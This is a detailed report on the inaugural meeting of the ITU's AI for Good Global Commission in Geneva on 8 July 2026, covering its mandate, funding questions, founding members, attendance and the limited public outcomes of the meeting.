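# The first meeting of the AI for Good Global Commission, Geneva, 8 July 2026

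## What the Commission is and why it met in Geneva

The AI for Good Global Commission is an advisory group of heads of state, ministers, company leaders and heads of international bodies. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, convened it. Its members, the Commissioners, first met on 8 July 2026 at the Palexpo convention centre in Geneva. The Commission has no power to make rules. It plans to bring leaders together, study questions about artificial intelligence and issue appeals, which governments and companies can accept or decline.

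Two other new bodies with overlapping subjects were active in Geneva the same week and are easy to confuse with the Commission. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum for governments and other participants, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is a group of 40 experts. The UN General Assembly, where every member state has a vote, created both, but no public document shows that governments voted on the Commission.

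### ITU and its AI summit

ITU was founded in 1865, eighty years before the UN. It coordinates the worldwide use of radio spectrum and satellite orbits and sets technical standards. Its members are 194 states and over 1,000 companies, universities and other organisations, according to ITU's *From principles to practice* (2026). The member states meet every four years at a Plenipotentiary Conference to set ITU's direction and elect its leaders. A Council of 48 member states governs between conferences, according to ITU's report on the Council's spring session (2026). Doreen Bogdan-Martin is Secretary-General, and ITU reports that she won a second term at the 2026 conference.

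ITU launched the AI for Good Global Summit in 2017 and holds it every year with more than 50 UN partners and with Switzerland as co-convener. The summit is part policy conference and part trade fair. ITU's advance programme (2026) listed 20,000 square metres of exhibition space, more than 200 technology demonstrations, a film festival and a robotics contest for young people, alongside sessions on standards and regulation. ITU also introduced a participation fee in 2026, but exempted member states, UN agencies, civil society organisations and anyone under 18. ITU's *AI for Good and WSIS Forum 2026 close with global push* (2026) reports over 12,000 participants from 177 countries for the whole week, including the parallel WSIS Forum on digital development.

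### The launch and the mandate

News of the Commission came out on 1 July in *UN launches "AI for Good" commission*, an article on the American news site Axios. The article called the Commission UN-backed, which is accurate in that ITU belongs to the UN system. But ITU is a specialised agency with its own membership, governing council and budget, so its projects are not automatically projects of the General Assembly.

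Bogdan-Martin formally announced the Commission on 2 July, jointly with Paul Kagame, the president of Rwanda, and Marc Benioff, who co-founded and runs the business-software company Salesforce. Salesforce's *Global leaders launch AI for Good Global Commission* (2026) contains the announcement and lists the 44 founding members. The three leaders presented the Commission as a link between the people who build AI, those who deploy it and those who make policy on it, with particular emphasis on developing countries and the 2.2 billion people who are still offline.

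The AI for Good Global Commission's *Strategic Overview*, a short undated paper, gives the fullest statement of the Commission's purpose. The "2022/04" in its web address cannot be its date, because the paper refers to the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, which governments first agreed to set up in September 2024. The stated aim is "not simply to advance dialogue" but to find "practical pathways" towards stronger trust, responsible innovation and greater human capability. The launch release and ITU's press material also use the phrase "practical pathways", but none of these texts defines it.

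The Commission plans to meet once a year, and the Overview gives it a long list of subjects. Commissioners are to consider what large language models can and cannot do, access to infrastructure, reliable data in many languages, and whether workforces are ready. They are also to look at how governments can balance fast innovation against transparency and accountability, what happens when a few organisations hold most of the computing power and data, and how heavy reliance on generative AI affects people's judgment and learning, especially among the young.

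Kagame and Benioff are co-chairs. Telecompaper's trade-press report *ITU formally launches 'AI for Good Global Commission'* says they serve an "initial term" but doesn't give its length. According to the Overview, Bogdan-Martin is "Permanent Vice-Chair". ITU also provides the secretariat, the staff who organise meetings and prepare papers. The co-chairs may therefore change while ITU keeps a leadership position and control of the daily work. The Overview doesn't specify whether the vice-chair position is permanent for Bogdan-Martin herself or for whoever is Secretary-General, but after her re-election the distinction makes little practical difference for now.

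The AI for Good Global Commission's *About Us* page divides the work into three activities:

- **Convene.** Leaders from government, business and international institutions meet every year at the Summit.
- **Examine.** The Commission studies how people, data, applications and AI agents (software that acts on a user's behalf) work together, so as to inform responses to new opportunities and risks.
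- **Advocate.** The Commission issues "clear calls to action", which it describes as short statements of shared priorities coupled with concrete initiatives.

According to the same page, the focus areas are trust, access and impact, and more Commissioners will join. The page does not cover how Commissioners reach a decision or what happens if some disagree with a call to action.

### Who created which body

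The Global Dialogue and the Scientific Panel originated in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation that the UN General Assembly adopted in September 2024. Governments then took eleven months to settle how the two bodies would work. On 26 August 2025, the General Assembly adopted without a vote the *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), usually cited as resolution 79/325. The resolution limited both bodies to the non-military uses of AI.

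The Assembly set the rules for appointing members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The UN Secretary-General runs an open call and recommends 40 people, whom the Assembly appoints for three years. Members serve in a personal capacity. They must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest when they apply and continue to do so afterwards. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff cannot serve. More than 2,600 people were candidates for the first Panel, according to ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa of the Philippines, who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021. Each year the Panel must give the Global Dialogue a "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary of the research, which may set out evidence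 on the opportunities and risks of AI but is not supposed to tell governments what to do. The Panel scheduled the launch of its preliminary report for 1 July, the day the Axios story appeared.

The Global Dialogue meets for up to two days a year, alternating between Geneva and New York. The President of the General Assembly names two co-chairs for each session, one from a developing country and one from a developed country. In 2026 these were the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar. Their task was to choose the main topics and summarize the discussion, not to negotiate a treaty. The Assembly wants the co-chairs of the 2027 session to consult governments and agree on "common understandings" about priorities for international AI governance. The Assembly may then decide whether to continue both bodies when it reviews the Compact.

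Like the Commission, the Panel and the Dialogue cannot bind a government or a company, but they differ from it in where their authority comes from and whom they answer to. The Assembly wrote the rules for the Panel and the Dialogue in public, appoints the Panel's members and can let both bodies lapse. ITU convened the Commission. The Overview, the About Us page and the launch release contain no selection procedure for Commissioners, no term of office for ordinary members and no rule on conflicts of interest. The last omission matters more than it would for most advisory groups because several Commissioners run companies that sell AI.

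The Commission says its work will "complement" the Panel and the Dialogue, but it claims no authority from either. Resolution 79/325 does not mention a commission, though the Assembly did encourage UN agencies to take the work of the Panel and the Dialogue into account when they help countries build AI skills and capacity. ITU's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2026) states that ITU belongs to the joint secretariat supporting the Panel and the Dialogue, and that it coordinated the first Global Dialogue with UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency. ITU was therefore helping to run all three bodies that week, which probably explains some of the confusion between them.

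### Mandate and money

The ITU Council was the obvious place for governments to approve the Commission. It met from 28 April to 8 May 2026, less than eight weeks before the launch, but the session's agenda, in the ITU Council's *Inaugural Plenary Meeting* (2026), has no item on the Commission. Bogdan-Martin's report to that session on ITU's AI work covers the Summit, training schemes, technical standards, the Panel and the Dialogue at some length but does not mention the Commission. The Council noted the report. ITU's account of the session lists no decision on the Commission, although it records an update on another advisory body, which ITU helped set up in 2024 to address the resilience of submarine cables.

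ITU could answer that it needed no new decision. In the March report, Bogdan-Martin described its AI activities as "grounded in mandates adopted by Member States" through earlier resolutions. Such a broad mandate might well cover an advisory group, but the Overview does not cite one. The Council scheduled the AI report for its fourth plenary meeting, on 4 May, and may have discussed the Commission there. However, the catalogue entry for ITU's *Provisional Summary record of the fourth Plenary meeting* (2026) shows that ITU restricts the record to users of TIES, its login system for members. Bosun Tijani, the Nigerian minister who chaired the Council session, is also a founding Commissioner. None of this amounts to Council approval. ITU's leadership most likely set up the Commission under its general authority, but the public documents do not confirm this.

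The Overview and the launch release also name no funder. In May, the ITU Council's *Allocations of savings achieved in 2025 budget implementation* (2026) put CHF 1 million from the previous year's savings into consultants and short-term staff for AI for Good in 2026 and 2027. The secretariat's proposal under the same title, ITU's *Allocations of savings achieved in 2025 budget implementation* (2026), lists the money's uses: publicity, signing up sponsors, recruiting members and partners, an online networking tool, standards work and technical guidance for developing countries. The list does not include the Commission, but staff on this budget could still work for it, since "AI for Good" is a loose label.

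Company money is the other possibility. ITU received about CHF 5.2 million in cash sponsorship in 2025, mostly for events, according to its *Report on voluntary contributions and sponsorships received in 2025* (2026). Microsoft gave CHF 180,000 for that year's Summit, the Chinese equipment maker ZTE gave CHF 75,670, and Amazon's cloud division gave CHF 75,000. All three sponsored the Summit again in 2026, and each company has a senior executive on the Commission. Salesforce is not among the 2025 contributors or on the list of 2026 sponsors that ITU published two weeks before the event.

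The Broadband Commission, the older ITU and UNESCO body on which ITU modelled the new commission, received CHF 44,007 from Huawei and CHF 7,990 from the satellite company Viasat in 2025. ITU therefore accepts company money for a commission of this type, but these payments predate the new commission and do not show who funds it. A report that the Council told the Secretary-General to prepare for the 2026 Plenipotentiary Conference may give a better answer. It is to cover the finances of AI for Good and its externally funded initiatives, including all voluntary and in-kind contributions.

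### The week of 6 to 10 July

| Day | What took place |
|---|---|
| Monday 6 July | The Global Dialogue and the WSIS Forum begin |
| Tuesday 7 July | The Global Dialogue ends; the Summit holds its "Day Zero" of demonstrations, competitions and workshops |
| Wednesday 8 July | The Summit and the WSIS Forum hold their formal openings; the Commission meets for the first time |
| Thursday 9 July | The Summit and the WSIS Forum continue |
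| Friday 10 July | The Summit and the WSIS Forum close |

The General Assembly fixed part of this order a year ahead, when it decided to hold the first Global Dialogue back-to-back with ITU's Summit. This allowed ITU to launch the Commission during an unusually well-attended week. Bogdan-Martin told the Summit on the morning of 8 July that leaders from more than 160 countries had just finished the Dialogue in the same building (*Together for AI for Good*, 2026). ITU placed the Commission's first meeting in the Summit's policy track, which it described as building on the Dialogue's work. The connection was only one of scheduling and presentation, since resolution 79/325 has no procedure for passing anything from the Dialogue to the Commission. The two will probably not meet in the same week in 2027, because the Dialogue moves to New York in May and the Commission stays with the Summit.

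## Who took part and how the day ran

Wednesday 8 July began with the Summit's formal opening and speeches. Kagame, Benioff and Bogdan-Martin then launched the Commission in a public conversation, and its first meeting followed. This order is based on several partial accounts by ITU, governments and Rwandan news sites. The accounts differ on some dates and give far more detail about who belongs to the Commission than about who attended.

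### From the opening ceremony to the first meeting

The exhibition had been open since Tuesday, but ITU scheduled the Summit's formal opening ceremony for Wednesday. Halla Tómasdóttir, the president of Iceland and a founding Commissioner, gave an opening address, which her office summarises in *No one country or actor can govern artificial intelligence* (2026). She argued that many groups must work together to set a framework for AI, because no country can govern the technology alone and no company "can earn trust alone". She also wanted young people to help make policy, since they will live with the results.

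Her case for shared responsibility is close to ITU's reasons for bringing governments and companies together. Her point about the young fits less well with the Commission's membership. The Commission's subjects include the effect of AI on young people, but its founding members are presidents, ministers, executives and heads of organisations, and none of them represents a youth body.

Kagame also gave a speech at the Summit before the launch. KT Press, a Rwandan news site, reports in *'I Thought I Needed a Break'* that he urged governments to invest in digital infrastructure, education and AI governance. He argued that Africa's young and fast-growing workforce could contribute a good deal to the global AI economy if more people had access to technology and skills. KT Press says only that he spoke "earlier at the summit", so the speech may not have been part of the opening ceremony.

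Participants on Wednesday also heard a message on behalf of Pope Leo XIV, according to the Austrian Catholic news agency Kathpress (*Vatikan wirkt mit beim KI-Gipfel in Genf*). The message stressed that the Holy See was open to dialogue. The Pope had devoted his first encyclical, in May, to protecting human beings in the age of AI. The Vatican also has an informal link to the Commission through the priest Eric Salobir, a founding member who is an "Expert to the Holy See".

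Kagame, Benioff and Bogdan-Martin then held the launch conversation on stage, discussing why AI needed such a body and what it could learn from the Broadband Commission. At least one other Commissioner, the Singaporean minister Josephine Teo, spoke in public that day. *Transcript of Minister Josephine Teo's Response* (2026), published by Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI), records an exchange from a session called "Scaling AI for Good – Introducing the New Global Commission", which Bogdan-Martin moderated. Teo had compared making AI a force for good to the patient work of tending a garden, and Bogdan-Martin's opening question was what a Commission that wanted to build a community of "AI Gardeners" could learn from Singapore. The exchange may have been a second part of the launch conversation or a separate session close to it.

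Paul Kagame's website states that he joined the other two for the fireside chat and "then chaired" the first meeting alongside them. *Kagame launches global AI commission*, published by Umunota, a second Rwandan news site, says he made remarks at an opening session of the Commission and chaired the inaugural meeting afterwards. The accounts may differ only in their labels, since the opening session could be the launch conversation or the first minutes of the meeting. Neither account says when the meeting started, how long it lasted, or whether the public or the press could watch it.

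### Tuesday or Wednesday

KT Press dates the launch conversation to Tuesday 7 July, but Umunota dates both the launch and the meeting to Wednesday 8 July, which is almost certainly right.

The best evidence comes from Singapore. MDDI's transcript is dated 8 July and records Bogdan-Martin mentioning that Teo spoke at the Global Dialogue "yesterday". That could mean Monday or Tuesday, since the Dialogue met on both days. But *Minister Josephine Teo's Visit to Geneva, Switzerland* (2026), an MDDI notice from the day before, gives the dates of the trip as 7 to 9 July. Teo would therefore have spoken at the Dialogue on Tuesday, and the session introducing the Commission took place on Wednesday.

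Two other official accounts date the first meeting to 8 July. One is the Kazakh government's statement on gov.kz, *Zhaslan Madiyev Joins the AI for Good Global Commission*. The other is *Kazakhstan's Deputy Prime Minister and AI Minister Joins ITU's AI for Good* (2026), which the RCC, a regional body for communications authorities in former Soviet states, published that day. According to Kagame's website, the launch conversation led straight into the meeting. A Tuesday launch would put a night between the two, which his office does not mention.

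allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026), a reprint of an article from the Kigali newspaper The New Times, provides weaker support. It went online late on Tuesday afternoon, Geneva time. It reports, citing Kagame's office, that he would attend the inaugural meeting, and does not mention any launch event earlier that day.

KT Press may have taken its date from the start of the Summit. Xinhua's *AI for Good Global Summit 2026 kicks off in Geneva* (2026), a set of captioned photographs from the Chinese state news agency, dates the Summit's opening to Tuesday, when visitors watched a dancing robot from the company AgiBot. ITU counted that day as "Day Zero", so the opening can reasonably be dated to either Tuesday or Wednesday. If KT Press dated the launch a day early, it probably did the same with Kagame's speech "earlier at the summit", which would put the speech on Wednesday too, though nothing rules out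 Tuesday.

Umunota has the right day but wrongly places the Commission's inauguration after the Summit, which ran until Friday 10 July. In its closing release, ITU describes the meeting as "at the heart of the summit".

The date of Tómasdóttir's speech is also unclear. Her office dated its item 9 July and wrote that she addressed the Summit "today", which would mean Thursday. But it also wrote that she addressed the closing session of the Global Dialogue "yesterday", and the Dialogue closed on Tuesday. Her office probably wrote the text on Wednesday and posted it the next day.

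### The 44 founding members

The technology news site ITEdgeNews reprinted ITU's launch release with the full list of 44 founding members. How they were chosen is mostly unknown, but the governments of Singapore and Kazakhstan each write that ITU invited their minister, which suggests that ITU itself picked at least the government members.

| Type | Founding members |
|---|---|
| Heads of state | Paul Kagame (Rwanda), Alar Karis (Estonia), Halla Tómasdóttir (Iceland) |
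| Ministers | Zhaslan Madiyev (Kazakhstan), Emma Theofelus (Namibia), Bosun Tijani (Nigeria), Josephine Teo (Singapore), Cina Lawson (Togo) |
| Company leaders, North America | Marc Benioff (Salesforce), Andy Jassy (Amazon), Jack Clark (Anthropic), Aidan Gomez (Cohere), Vishal Talwar (FedEx), Lu Zhang (Fusion Fund), will.i.am (FYI.AI), James Manyika (Google), Brad Smith (Microsoft), Jensen Huang (Nvidia), Albert Bourla (Pfizer), Cristiano Amon (Qualcomm), Chamath Palihapitiya (Social Capital) |
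| Company leaders, Europe | Julie Sweet (Accenture), Denis Machuel (Adecco), Lakshmi Mittal (ArcelorMittal), Cécile Béliot (Bel), David Schwimmer (London Stock Exchange Group), Christel Heydemann (Orange), André Hoffmann (Roche), Margherita Della Valle (Vodafone) |
| Company leaders, Asia | Sunil Bharti Mittal (Bharti Enterprises), Anthony Tan (Grab), Mukesh Ambani (Reliance Industries), Ren Ito (Sakana AI), Xu Ziyang (ZTE) |
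| Company leader, Africa | Ralph Mupita (MTN) |
| International bodies | Doreen Bogdan-Martin (ITU), Lerato Mataboge (African Union), Alexander De Croo (UN Development Programme), Khaled El-Enany (UNESCO), Daren Tang (World Intellectual Property Organization), Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala (World Trade Organization) |
| Other | Jesper Brodin (The B Team and IKEA Foundation), Vivek Badrinath (GSMA), Eric Salobir (Human Technology Foundation) |

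Members who help govern a country are counted below under that country's region, and everyone else under the region of their organisation's head office. Five bodies with worldwide membership have a separate column.

| Type | Africa | Asia | Europe | North America | Worldwide | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head of state | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Minister | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Company leader | 1 | 5 | 8 | 13 | 0 | 27 |
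| International body | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| Other | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| **Total** | **6** | **7** | **13** | **13** | **5** | **44** |

A few of these placements are judgement calls. Accenture counts as European here because its legal seat is in Ireland, but it does much of its business in the United States. Counting it as North American would give North America 14 members and Europe 12. Brodin chairs The B Team, a group of business leaders who campaign for responsible business, and he counts as European through the IKEA Foundation in the Netherlands. GSMA, the trade association of the world's mobile operators, has its head office in London. It represents companies but isn't one itself, so the business side of the Commission arguably has 28 members rather than 27.

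Counting members by nationality also changes Africa's total. Whitehead (2026), in *Africa Takes Eight Seats on New AI for Good Global Commission*, gives Africa two more seats than the table does. The figures match if El-Enany, an Egyptian, and Okonjo-Iweala, a Nigerian, count as African members, although both lead organisations that answer to governments worldwide.

Company leaders hold about six in ten seats and governments fewer than two in ten. All 13 North American members lead or help lead companies, and neither the American nor the Canadian government has a seat. By contrast, four of Africa's six members come from governments and one from a company. China's only member is the head of ZTE. None of the eight governments on the list belongs in its own right to the G20, the forum of the world's largest economies.

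The three heads of state differ in what they can commit their countries to. Kagame runs the Rwandan government, while Karis and Tómasdóttir hold largely ceremonial offices in parliamentary systems and bring prestige and a public platform more than control over policy or budgets. Some of the ministers are responsible for digital affairs and may well have more say over AI in their own countries than those two presidents have in theirs.

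The company members include Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Sakana AI, which build AI models or the chips that run them, but not OpenAI or Meta. The large telecoms contingent of Bharti, MTN, Orange, Vodafone, Reliance, ZTE and GSMA is unsurprising, since the UN's telecoms agency put the commission together. The other companies are in industries ranging from steel and pharmaceuticals to parcel delivery and cheese, and most are likely to buy AI rather than sell it. Some companies are not represented by their chief executives. Google's member is its president for research, labs, technology and society, and FedEx's is its chief digital and information officer.

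Umunota also mentions members from academia and civil society, but nobody on the list represents a university. Whether Brodin and Salobir count as civil society members is disputed, and campaigners have complained about who is missing.

Axios, which broke the news of the Commission on 1 July, reported that its members included a policymaker from Saudi Arabia, but the list published a day later has no Saudi member. The list includes Togo's minister, whom Axios left out. The simplest explanation is that Axios worked from an earlier draft or that a Saudi invitee had not yet accepted. The Commission launched with 44 members and expects to add more.

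### Who was in the room

Official accounts confirm that four of the 44 members attended the first meeting. According to Kagame's website, he chaired it alongside Benioff and Bogdan-Martin, and Umunota names the same three. Iceland's presidency states that Tómasdóttir attended, and a caption on its page also places her there. Other members surely attended too, but the organisers' summary, ITU's closing release, attributes calls for action to "Commissioners" and names only the co-chairs and vice-chair. The release also appeared as eTrade for all's *Geneva Digital Week unites the world to harness AI for humanity* (2026). Several accounts say the Commission "brings together" 44 people or more than 40 leaders, but this describes its membership, not attendance at the meeting.

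The evidence that Teo attended is almost as strong as it is for the four. Her ministry announced that she would attend both the launch and the inaugural meeting, and its transcript shows that she was on stage in Geneva that day. She would have missed the meeting only if her plans had changed at the last moment.

Madiyev probably attended too. The Kazakh government describes what "participants" discussed but does not state outright that he was one of them. He was in Geneva that week. *Kazakhstan's National Pavilion* (2026), a Kazakh news report from kt.kz, places him at the opening of his country's stand on the margins of the Summit. The omission could be loose drafting, since the government statement also wrongly calls Jack Clark the CEO of Anthropic and Brad Smith the CEO of Microsoft.

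Karis's attendance is harder to confirm. The Commission's *Commissioner — H.E. President Alar Karis* shows that he is a member. Logos Press' *Geneva Hosts Debate on Europe's Sovereign AI at AI for Good Summit*, a Moldovan preview of the event, names him among the Summit's participants, but it probably relied on the programme, and he could have cancelled. Unlike the Icelandic and Rwandan presidencies, his office does not seem to have published a statement about the meeting.

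The founding list shows that Theofelus of Namibia and Tijani of Nigeria were members, but not whether they attended. The Icelandic presidency mentions Theofelus as a fellow Commissioner but doesn't say she was present. It remains unclear whether either minister attended, or whether Lawson of Togo did. Saudi Arabia had no founding member who could have attended, despite what Axios had heard a week earlier.

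It is also unclear which company leaders attended, apart from Benioff. The Singaporean notice and the Kazakh statement both list Huang, Jassy and Smith as Commissioners, and the Kazakh statement adds Clark. Axios named all four and Gomez. These texts only list members, and two of the three appeared before the meeting, so they do not show who travelled to Geneva. ITU's closing release, Kagame's website and Umunota do not mention deputies, so a company could have sent a senior colleague, arranged a video link or left its seat empty without it being recorded in these accounts.

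The musician and entrepreneur will.i.am is a partial exception. ITU reports that he spoke about skills and education at Summit events throughout the week, in his separate role as a goodwill ambassador for its AI Skills Coalition. He could easily have gone to the meeting, but ITU does not report that he did. Tang and Okonjo-Iweala could also have attended easily, since their organisations have their headquarters in Geneva, but that is not evidence that either did.

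## What was discussed and what the meeting produced

The fullest description of the agenda came a week before the meeting, in the 1 July Axios article that broke the news of the Commission. Benioff told Axios that the first meeting would focus on areas where the group was "uniquely positioned to act together". He named AI infrastructure; the use of AI in health, education, food security and disaster response; and trust and safety. After the meeting, Kagame's office and the Kazakh government each published only a few lines about it, and ITU summed up the result in one sentence.

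### Benioff's agenda and the three focus areas

The AI for Good Global Commission's About Us page lists three focus areas, called AI Trust, AI Access and AI Impact. Each matches one part of Benioff's agenda.

| Focus area | What the Commission plans to do | Benioff's agenda item |
|---|---|---|
| AI Trust | Examine how much intervention responsible AI needs, and from whom, while still enabling innovation and economic resilience | Trust and safety |
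| AI Access | Close gaps in infrastructure and skills, particularly in developing countries | AI infrastructure |
| AI Impact | Identify the global problems that AI can best address and secure public-private commitments to speed up solutions | Health, education, food security and disaster response |

AI Trust is largely about regulation, although the word does not appear on the page. "Intervention" could come from parliaments, standards bodies or the companies themselves, and the page does not specify which. Its condition that innovation must continue is compatible with having few new rules for AI. Agreement will probably be hardest here, since governments are "miles apart" on how to regulate AI, as Axios put it.

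The page also lists "promoting public trust" as an aim. Trust is different from safety, the word Benioff used, because a publicity campaign could raise trust without making any product safer. The page links trust to "responsible AI" but does not define that term.

The area could cover many problems. Jane Munga studies African technology policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank. In *Another Commission for Global AI Governance* (2026), she proposes that the Commission use the area to tackle disruption to jobs, AI models that exclude African languages, the exploitation of workers who label data, and governments that use AI to track down their critics. Nothing published about the meeting shows that Commissioners discussed most of these problems.

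AI Access concerns what a country needs before it can use AI widely. Benioff mentioned only infrastructure, while the Commission's page adds skills and "readiness". The figures Munga cites for Africa indicate the size of the task. The continent has under 1% of the world's data-centre capacity, and only 5% of its AI specialists can get the computing power they need. Only 36% of Africans use the internet, and just 53% of people in sub-Saharan Africa have electricity, so in many places AI infrastructure would have to start with power lines and mobile coverage.

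Money is the obvious obstacle. The African Development Bank puts the continent's yearly shortfall in infrastructure finance at between $68 billion and $100 billion, according to Munga, and a proposed $60 billion Africa AI Fund has yet to start. She thinks the Commission's many company members offer a chance to raise private capital. The published accounts of the meeting do not mention finance.

The AI Impact focus area covers two questions, which global problems AI is best suited to and who will commit to acting on them. Benioff had named four such problems before the Commission met. Kagame's published remarks name healthcare, education and energy, and the African Union's AI strategy, as Munga summarises it, prioritises agriculture, health, education and climate change. Health and education appear on all three lists, so they are the most likely areas for a joint project. The second question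 is easier for outsiders to check, because AI Impact is the only focus area whose description promises "commitments", which a company or government either makes or does not.

Several subjects in the AI for Good Global Commission's *Strategic Overview*, such as the concentration of computing power and AI's effect on young people, do not clearly fit the focus areas or Benioff's agenda. The *Overview* also covers how societies should respond when AI has unintended or harmful results, and proposes learning from past policies on social media platforms. The Commission could fit all of these subjects under AI Trust, but it could easily leave out the concentration of computing power, which is an awkward subject for a group that includes Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia.

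### What participants reported

Paul Kagame's remarks are the only published ones that a Commissioner may have made at the meeting. According to his website, he argued that connectivity "is no longer the end goal" because growth now depends on data. He said that AI would change healthcare, education, energy and other sectors, and that the Commission had to ensure that this did not widen existing divisions. He called the task urgent and expected difficulties. "The objective isn't just to have a conversation," he said, adding that whatever the members agreed had to lead to practical results.

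The website does not specify where Kagame said this, and the paragraph below his remarks covers both the launch conversation and the meeting. Umunota's *Kagame launches global AI commission, calls for action* (2026) places the remarks at the opening of the Commission's first session, but with different wording. In its version, Kagame says that "we have entered the age of data" and that the task is "not simply to exchange ideas". The two texts make the same points in nearly the same order, so they are almost certainly versions of one speech, which Umunota may have paraphrased or translated. The website's wording is safer to quote because it comes from Kagame's own office.

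Umunota is probably right that Kagame opened the meeting with these remarks. In the website's text he speaks "as a commission", which suits an address to fellow members. The remarks also do not overlap with allAfrica's quotations from the launch conversation, although he talked about the importance of delivery there too. However, neither publisher provides a recording or a full transcript.

Kagame's point about connectivity seems to have been that a connection is no longer enough by itself. Umunota reports that he still considered wider internet access essential, and more than six in ten Africans are still offline, according to Munga's figures. This reading fits the Commission's Access area, which covers skills as well as infrastructure.

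The other account of the discussion comes from Kazakhstan, whose deputy prime minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, is a Commissioner. According to the government's statement on gov.kz, participants discussed international cooperation on AI, trustworthy AI, the digital divide and wider access to modern technologies. International cooperation is a very general topic, and the others fall under AI Trust and AI Access. None falls under AI Impact, so either the members spent little time on health, food and disasters or the statement omits those subjects.

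This list is plausible, but it is hard to tell how reliable it is, and it adds little to what ITU had announced beforehand. The next paragraph of the same statement describes the Commission's future work in almost the same words: trustworthy AI, the digital divide and access. ITU's launch announcement, also published by IT Edge News as *President Kagame, Salesforce CEO Benioff and ITU Secretary-General launch AI for Good*, had already called digital divides "a key focus". An official could therefore have written the Kazakh summary from the Commission's published aims, without notes from the meeting.

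A Kazakh news report, DKNews' *Kazakhstan joins the global AI elite as Zhaslan Madiyev enters UN-backed Commission*, gives the same topics and adds that the discussions focused on turning global ambitions into practical initiatives for governments and businesses. The passage names no initiative, and the added detail could be the reporter's interpretation of the Commission's phrase "practical pathways". Neither Kazakh text records what Madiyev said, if he spoke. He is the only Commissioner from the former Soviet states that RCC covers.

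Iceland's presidency does not report any contribution to the meeting from Halla Tómasdóttir. Her published words come from her address to the Summit, not from remarks to the Commission. The published exchange between Josephine Teo of Singapore and Bogdan-Martin was also not part of the meeting and took place in a public session. Benioff's reported remarks from that day, in which he called for "multistakeholder dialogue", come from the launch conversation.

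The accounts therefore give a rough list of topics but no one's position on them. They do not show, for example, whether ministers and company leaders disagreed over regulation or whether anyone asked to change the agenda. They also do not quote any company leader speaking inside the meeting, although company leaders hold most of the seats.

### The call for urgent action

ITU reported the outcome two days later, in its closing release for the week. It said Commissioners "called for urgent action on trust, equitable access, and real-world AI solutions". The same sentence refers to AI's "unparalleled potential to address global challenges". ITU does not quote a text, name the Commissioners who made the call, or specify who should do what, or by when.

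ITU's sentence largely repeats the launch announcement. As carried by the South African news site IT-Online five days before the meeting, the announcement gave the Commission's aims as strengthening trust, expanding access and using AI on "real-world challenges at the speed the technology demands". ITU's sentence has the same three subjects in the same order, with "urgent" in place of the phrase about speed. The only visible addition is "equitable" before "access", which could reflect the discussion, especially as Kagame had spoken about widening divisions, but could equally be a press officer's choice.

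The sentence also falls short of the Commission's own standard, which requires a call to action to come with concrete initiatives. ITU's report contains priorities but no initiatives. The sentence is best read as a summary of what members said at the meeting, not as the Commission's first formal call to action.

Later summaries can make the meeting's result look firmer than it is. The International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD), which reports on UN meetings, wrote that the Commission's first meeting "called for urgent action", whereas ITU had attributed the call to "Commissioners". IISD's wording could suggest that the Commission had adopted a common position, which ITU did not claim.

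The AI for Good Global Commission's home page, in a copy from August, introduces the three leaders, repeats the purpose from the Overview and invites visitors to sign up for news. It has no communiqué, call to action or recording, and lists no working groups, pledges or deadlines. General web and news searches don't find any of these either, but they can miss ITU News items and session videos, so ITU may still have published an account or a recording there. The members may also have made promises in private.

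| Possible output | Public evidence |
|---|---|
| Communiqué or agreed statement | None found |
| Call to action with concrete initiatives | None found; ITU reports only a general call for urgent action |
| Recording or minutes | None found |
| Working groups | None found |
| Pledges of money, technology or policy | None found |
| Deadlines or targets | None found |
| Next meeting | No date found, but the Commission plans to meet every year at the Summit |

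Munga's article, written three weeks after the meeting, discusses the Commission's mission, two of its focus areas and its African members, but cites no decision or pledge. She writes that the Commission's "inaugural meetings will be crucial in setting an agenda", which suggests she thought that work still lay ahead. She may have overlooked a document, but she would probably have mentioned a financial pledge for African infrastructure if she had known of one, because it would have been central to her argument.

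None of this makes the meeting a failure by ordinary standards, since new advisory groups often spend their first session on introductions and plans, and this one had to fit into a single day of a crowded Summit. But Kagame set a higher standard when he asked for practical outcomes from whatever the members agreed. Outsiders cannot yet judge the meeting by that standard because there is no public list of what the members agreed.

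### Whether the meeting adopted the focus areas

The three focus areas, which are the most specific statement of the Commission's priorities, were drafted before the first meeting. A copy of the About Us page from 30 June 2026, eight days before the members met and two days before the formal announcement, already lists all three and states that the Commission "has identified" them.

ITU most likely wrote the page, since it provides the secretariat. The co-chairs may have helped, and Benioff certainly knew the outline by 1 July, when Axios published his agenda. ITU could also have consulted other Commissioners by letter or phone before the launch, but no source describes this.

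The members may still have approved the list on 8 July. Umunota comes closest to reporting this, writing that the meeting formally launched the Commission's "global agenda". But it does not quote a decision, and it describes the agenda as international cooperation, responsible and inclusive governance, and sustainable development. These aims are looser than the three focus areas, and they read more like a general description of the Commission than a record of something the members adopted.

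The August copy of the page has the same wording for the focus areas as the June copy, but it omits civil society from the list of groups whose leaders the Commission brings together and adds a sentence about new Commissioners who are "set to join". The office of the President of Iceland reproduced that sentence on 9 July, so ITU had written it by the day after the meeting. ITU could have written it as early as the launch, and neither edit is good evidence of a decision by the members.

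The Commission intends to revisit its priorities as AI gains new capabilities, so the focus areas are not final. Members could have asked for changes in July, but the August page shows none.

### Other announcements that week

ITU's closing release covers the whole week and has one sentence on the Commission, among announcements by other groups. Several of those announcements are on subjects close to the Commission's focus areas, so a reader could easily credit the Commission with work it did not do.

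| Announcement | Who was responsible |
|---|---|
| A focus group on trust and identity for people and AI agents | ITU, at the Summit |
| Three new partners for training in AI skills | The AI Skills Coalition, at its annual meeting |
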